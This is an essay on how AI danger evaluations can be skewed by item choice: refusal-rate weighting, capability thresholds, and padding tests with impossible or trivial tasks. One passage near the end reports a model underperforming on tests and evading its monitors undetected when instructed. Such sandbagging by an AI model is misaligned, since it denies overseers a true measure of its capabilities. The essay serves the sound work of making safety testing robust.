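A tester can estimate the average failure rate without millions of ordinary prompts by testing 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary requests separately, then weighting the two rates by how common each kind is in real use. Suppose 0.1% of real requests are harmful, and the model fails on 20 of the harmful test requests and none of the ordinary ones. The weighted estimate is 0.002%, so the unweighted rate of 1% is 500 times too high. More ordinary requests would make the estimate more precise without pulling it down. The harmful requests still have to resemble those that users send, because adding blatant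 ones would lower the failure rate for that group and therefore the weighted average.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this kind of measurement. In the GPT-5.6 card, it forecasts changes in disallowed content by simulating the model's deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, it ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its own internal use of Codex. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models got the same tasks, so the routine ones can't explain the difference. But public use may differ from OpenAI's internal use.

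The average violation rate in real use is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse. Someone who wants dangerous help can ask again, reword the request, and concentrate on the subjects that the model handles worst. A few hundred such people among millions of users would barely raise the average, even if the model eventually helped all of them.

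## Danger thresholds: how the choice of items can decide the result

Refusal tests measure what a model is willing to do, but developers also test what it is able to do, because their safety policies require stronger protections once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without people. Nobody can safely test these abilities directly, so developers use substitute tasks and decide in advance roughly what score would be worrying.

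These decisions can delay a model's development and release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of both for GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened protections, after evidence that the model might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

### Rules in current use

For the High level in biology, OpenAI compares models with human experts on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting:

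| Test | Questions | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are estimates of the score an 80th-percentile expert would get. The tacit knowledge threshold is the score of the experts' most common answers. OpenAI uses the last column because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. GPT-6 Astra scored above three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High.

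On the tacit knowledge test, the result depends on how the tester handles refusals. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 errors. The model falls below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as passes. SecureBio, which tested the model separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

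OpenAI uses fixed cut-offs for the Critical level in biology. In one test, the model predicts how well 1,100 variants of a viral shell will package, and its score is the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory results. The cut-off is 0.600, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528. It also missed the cut-offs on the other three tests, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. OpenAI calls the cut-offs preliminary and says most were difficult to set.

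Anthropic sometimes judges a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. It decided that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, noting that the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Other decisions rest on overall judgment. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card, the company's policy has put less emphasis on yes/no thresholds since February 2026.

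In cybersecurity, the evidence can be a single very hard task. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test close to the second condition. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to break into. Unlike earlier ranges, it has strong security controls and no planted way in.

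Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The institute said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both newer models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are good evidence of a high success rate under those conditions, but they all come from one network.

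### How impossible tasks can make a model look safe

Suppose a policy treats a model as dangerous if it passes more than 50% of a set of tasks. A model that passes 18 of 30 scores 60%, so the policy treats it as dangerous. If the developer adds ten tasks that no model can do, or ten irrelevant ones that this model happens to fail, the score falls to 18 out of 40, or 45%. The policy no longer treats the model as dangerous, even though it can still do the same 18 dangerous tasks.

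Suppose a model passes 18 of 30 tasks in a danger test with a threshold of 50%. Adding seven impossible tasks would lower its score to 18 out of 37, or about 49%. In general, if a model passes a share a of n tasks and the threshold is t, the developer needs to add more than n(a/t − 1) impossible tasks to bring the score below the threshold. Deleting easy tasks also works. If ten of the 18 passes are on tasks that every model can do, removing those tasks leaves 8 passes out of 20, or 40%. This would be normal maintenance on a capability benchmark, but in a danger test, a task can be easy for every current model and still be dangerous.

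The effect on other rules depends on whether the tester remeasures the reference after changing the pool. Suppose the experts pass 15 of the original 30 tasks and an earlier model passes 16. In the last column below, the tester adds ten copies of a task that both references pass and the new model fails.

| Rule for calling the new model dangerous | Ten trivial tasks added | Ten impossible tasks added | Ten copies added |
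|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above a fixed 50% | Yes (70%) | No (45%) | No (45%) |
| Beats the experts' old score of 50% | Yes (70%) | No (45%) | No (45%) |
| Beats experts who also take the new tasks | Yes (28 to 25) | Yes (18 to 15) | No (18 to 25) |
| Beats an earlier model that also takes the new tasks | Yes (28 to 26) | Yes (18 to 16) | No (18 to 26) |
| Solves one named hard task, as it did before | Yes | Yes | Yes |
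| Solves whichever task is now the hardest | Yes | No | Yes |

Before the change, the answer is yes under every rule. An expert baseline protects the decision from impossible tasks only if the experts attempt them too. GPT-6 Astra scores 90% on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test. Adding eight impossible questions would lower its score to 79%, just below the original 80% threshold. If the experts also failed those questions, the threshold would fall to 71% and the model would stay above it.

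Trivial tasks can also cause false alarms. A model that passes 12 of 30 tasks is below a 50% threshold, but adding seven trivial tasks that it passes would put it above. Trivial items can also easily push a rank correlation over a cut-off. Suppose someone added about 63 variants of the viral shell that obviously don't work to the original 1,100, and GPT-6 Astra ranked them all at the bottom, in random order. Its correlation would rise from 0.528 to 0.600, even though its predictions about the original variants were no better.

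When a new model is compared with an earlier one, adding trivial or impossible items preserves their order but shrinks the gap between their scores. If a policy requires extra review only when a new model scores, say, ten points better than the last, adding enough impossible tasks will avoid the review. Anthropic's observation that Sonnet 5 did worse on every evaluation is less vulnerable to padding. Adding tests makes such a finding harder to obtain, because a single test on which Sonnet 5 did better would have broken the pattern.

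A rule based on the hardest task fails differently, because someone can always build a harder one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of the AI Security Institute's ranges. The institute reported that a later version solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and the previously unsolved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If the rule had required a model to solve the institute's hardest range, that version would have met the rule only until the institute introduced Zero Energy. The rule therefore has to name a specific task, and the decision has to stand when someone builds a harder one.

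The same problem occurs when a developer combines several tests. GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of four High thresholds in biology. Adding two tests that no model can pass would make the count three of six, which is no longer a majority. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may be saturated. GPT-6 Astra is above the threshold on both, so without them the count would be one of two. OpenAI doesn't describe its decision as a majority vote, so neither change would automatically lower the rating, but a reader who sees only the count could be misled.

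### Tasks that are impossible by accident

Impossible tasks can end up in a test by accident. OpenAI dropped OPQA, a test of AI research skills, partly because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. Such tasks lower a model's score. On a danger test, a lower score makes the model look safer, so the developer has less reason to look for broken tasks than on an ordinary benchmark, where they make the model look worse than it is.

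A limit on time or computing power can also make a task impossible. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on computing power changes how difficult a task agents can solve. GPT-6 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, according to Constantin. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures and brought its pass rate closer to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. Pass rates therefore need to be reported with the limit used.

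### What experiments on dataset selection found

The best evidence that the choice of items can decide a result comes from outside safety testing. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), the paper that accompanied an expanded collection of datasets for classifying time series, tests a deliberately bad method that discards the first quarter of every series and compares the rest in the standard way. This method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets picked for the purpose, but it was clearly worse across the whole archive.

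In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can change the ranking of serious forecasting methods. They tested 13 methods, from simple formulas to neural networks, on 13 public datasets, then ranked the methods on smaller selections of those datasets. Published studies in this field typically use three to six datasets.

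By choosing which four datasets to use, a researcher could make 46% of the methods (6 of 13) rank first and 77% rank in the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, each ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a researcher could present either as the best method by choosing five datasets that favored it.

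These figures describe the best case for someone searching for a favourable selection. There are 715 ways to pick four datasets from 13, and a method counts if it wins on any one of these selections. A researcher who picked four datasets at random would mislead readers less often.

The idea applies to language models too. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues coined the term "benchmark lottery" for how a model's rank depends on which tasks a benchmark includes. More recently, Oh looked at each pair of leading models on the ten leaderboards mentioned earlier and searched for the smallest set of datasets whose removal would reverse their order. Removing a fifth of the datasets or fewer could reverse 32% of the pairs on a speech recognition leaderboard, 35% on MMLU and 75% on a forecasting leaderboard that used squared errors. Scoring the same forecasting models and datasets by absolute errors lowered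 that 75% to 57%.

Leaders failed Oh's three checks about as often when the analysis used all 57 MMLU subjects as when it used as few as 7. Oh attributes this to subjects in the same benchmark not being independent, so each added subject provides less evidence than an independent one would.

A danger test compares one model with a threshold, so the choice of items can affect the result even more. If a model passes 18 of 30 tasks and the developer publishes 20 of them, the published score can be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on which 20 it chooses.

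### Sensitivity is not proof of bad faith

None of these experiments shows that anyone rigged a test. Roque and colleagues define cherry-picking as a "deliberate or random" process, so their use of the word doesn't imply intent. *The UCR Time Series Archive* discusses a study that used 48 of 85 available datasets, and it concludes that outsiders can't tell whether the researchers made a fair choice before seeing any results.

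An outsider can at least calculate how likely a selection would be by chance. If a method comes first on only 3 of the 715 possible sets of four datasets, and its inventors report one of those three, a random choice would have picked one of them about 0.4% of the time. This would justify asking how they chose. But researchers rarely choose datasets at random, and a method built for electricity data will naturally be tested on electricity datasets, where it does well. Records showing that someone dropped tasks after seeing the results would be stronger evidence of cherry-picking.

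OpenAI's recent changes don't look like an attempt to obtain a lower rating. It retired two tests for the Critical level in biology, but GPT-6 Astra had scored far below the threshold on both (0% on one, with a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, with a threshold of 90%), so dropping them removed reassuring results. One of the tests was also flawed, because a variable's name revealed the number of correct answers. In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the model the highest rating even though this put the company at a considerable disadvantage. Developers also advertise their models' abilities, so they don't always want a low score. But this evidence only concerns particular decisions, and a policy should still work for a developer with worse motives.

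### Defences against a composed pool

**Fixing the items and weights in advance** stops a developer from choosing them after seeing the results, but the developer can still choose tasks it already expects models to fail. A fixed pool also becomes outdated. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, knew of no automated test for the company's higher threshold newer than one from May 2026. A developer replacing a test can report the old and new ones together once, as OpenAI did with the two it retired.

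Publishing item-level results lets others find tasks that every model fails and recompute the score without them. Jiang and colleagues have started a public repository, OpenEval, for such results. The correlation check that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty items could then reveal some irrelevant tasks too. Item-level results don't show which tasks a developer considered and left out, so the developer would also have to publish its list of candidate tasks.

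Publishing all the test items is risky when they are instructions for making weapons, and it can make the test less valid. In one task from ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different published flaw it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 recent flaws. A developer could publish the passes and failures and keep the tasks secret, but then outsiders couldn't judge whether each task was relevant.

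A model could also fail on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it was able to underperform on tests without being detected. In a table of results, a task the model fails on purpose looks the same as one that is too hard for it, so none of the defences based on the pool would catch this.

**Outside control of the pool** takes the choice of items away from the company that benefits. But outsiders make mistakes too, like the setup error in Zero Energy, and different pools can give different results. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts saw the model break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. If the Critical rating had depended on Irregular's pool alone, it might well have been lower. Outside testers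 also usually depend on the developer for early access, so the developer can still influence what they have time to run.

**Reporting by difficulty band** keeps impossible tasks from lowering the scores on easier ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, with none of the seven Elite challenges solved. Overall, the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%. Adding 100 unsolvable Elite challenges would cut the overall rate to 26% but leave the rates in the other bands unchanged.

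Difficulty bands are useful only if their labels are accurate. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly with each step, from 14% on Easy to 17% on Hard. The labels therefore don't match what is difficult for these models, and someone could hide impossible tasks in a lower band. Small bands also give imprecise estimates, since zero successes on seven challenges is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%.

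**Recomputing the score without uninformative items** undoes the simplest manipulation, which is adding impossible tasks. In the example, removing the ten impossible tasks returns the model's score to 18 out of 30. But if the tester also removes trivial tasks, the score can fall below the threshold, as deleting ten easy tasks showed, unless the threshold is adjusted too. This method also leaves in copies of tasks that separate models, and irrelevant tasks that only some models fail.

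Removing every task that no model has solved can delete the most important warning. When GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best model, its results on the Zero Energy range would have looked exactly like those on a broken task. A tester following this rule would have removed the range, which GPT-6 Astra then solved in every completed run. A better rule is to remove a task only if it is shown to be faulty, and to keep any task that a person has solved under the same conditions. Zero Energy is difficult even for that rule because nobody planted a way in, so until a model succeeded, testers could not tell whether a failure meant that the model was too weak or that the network was secure.
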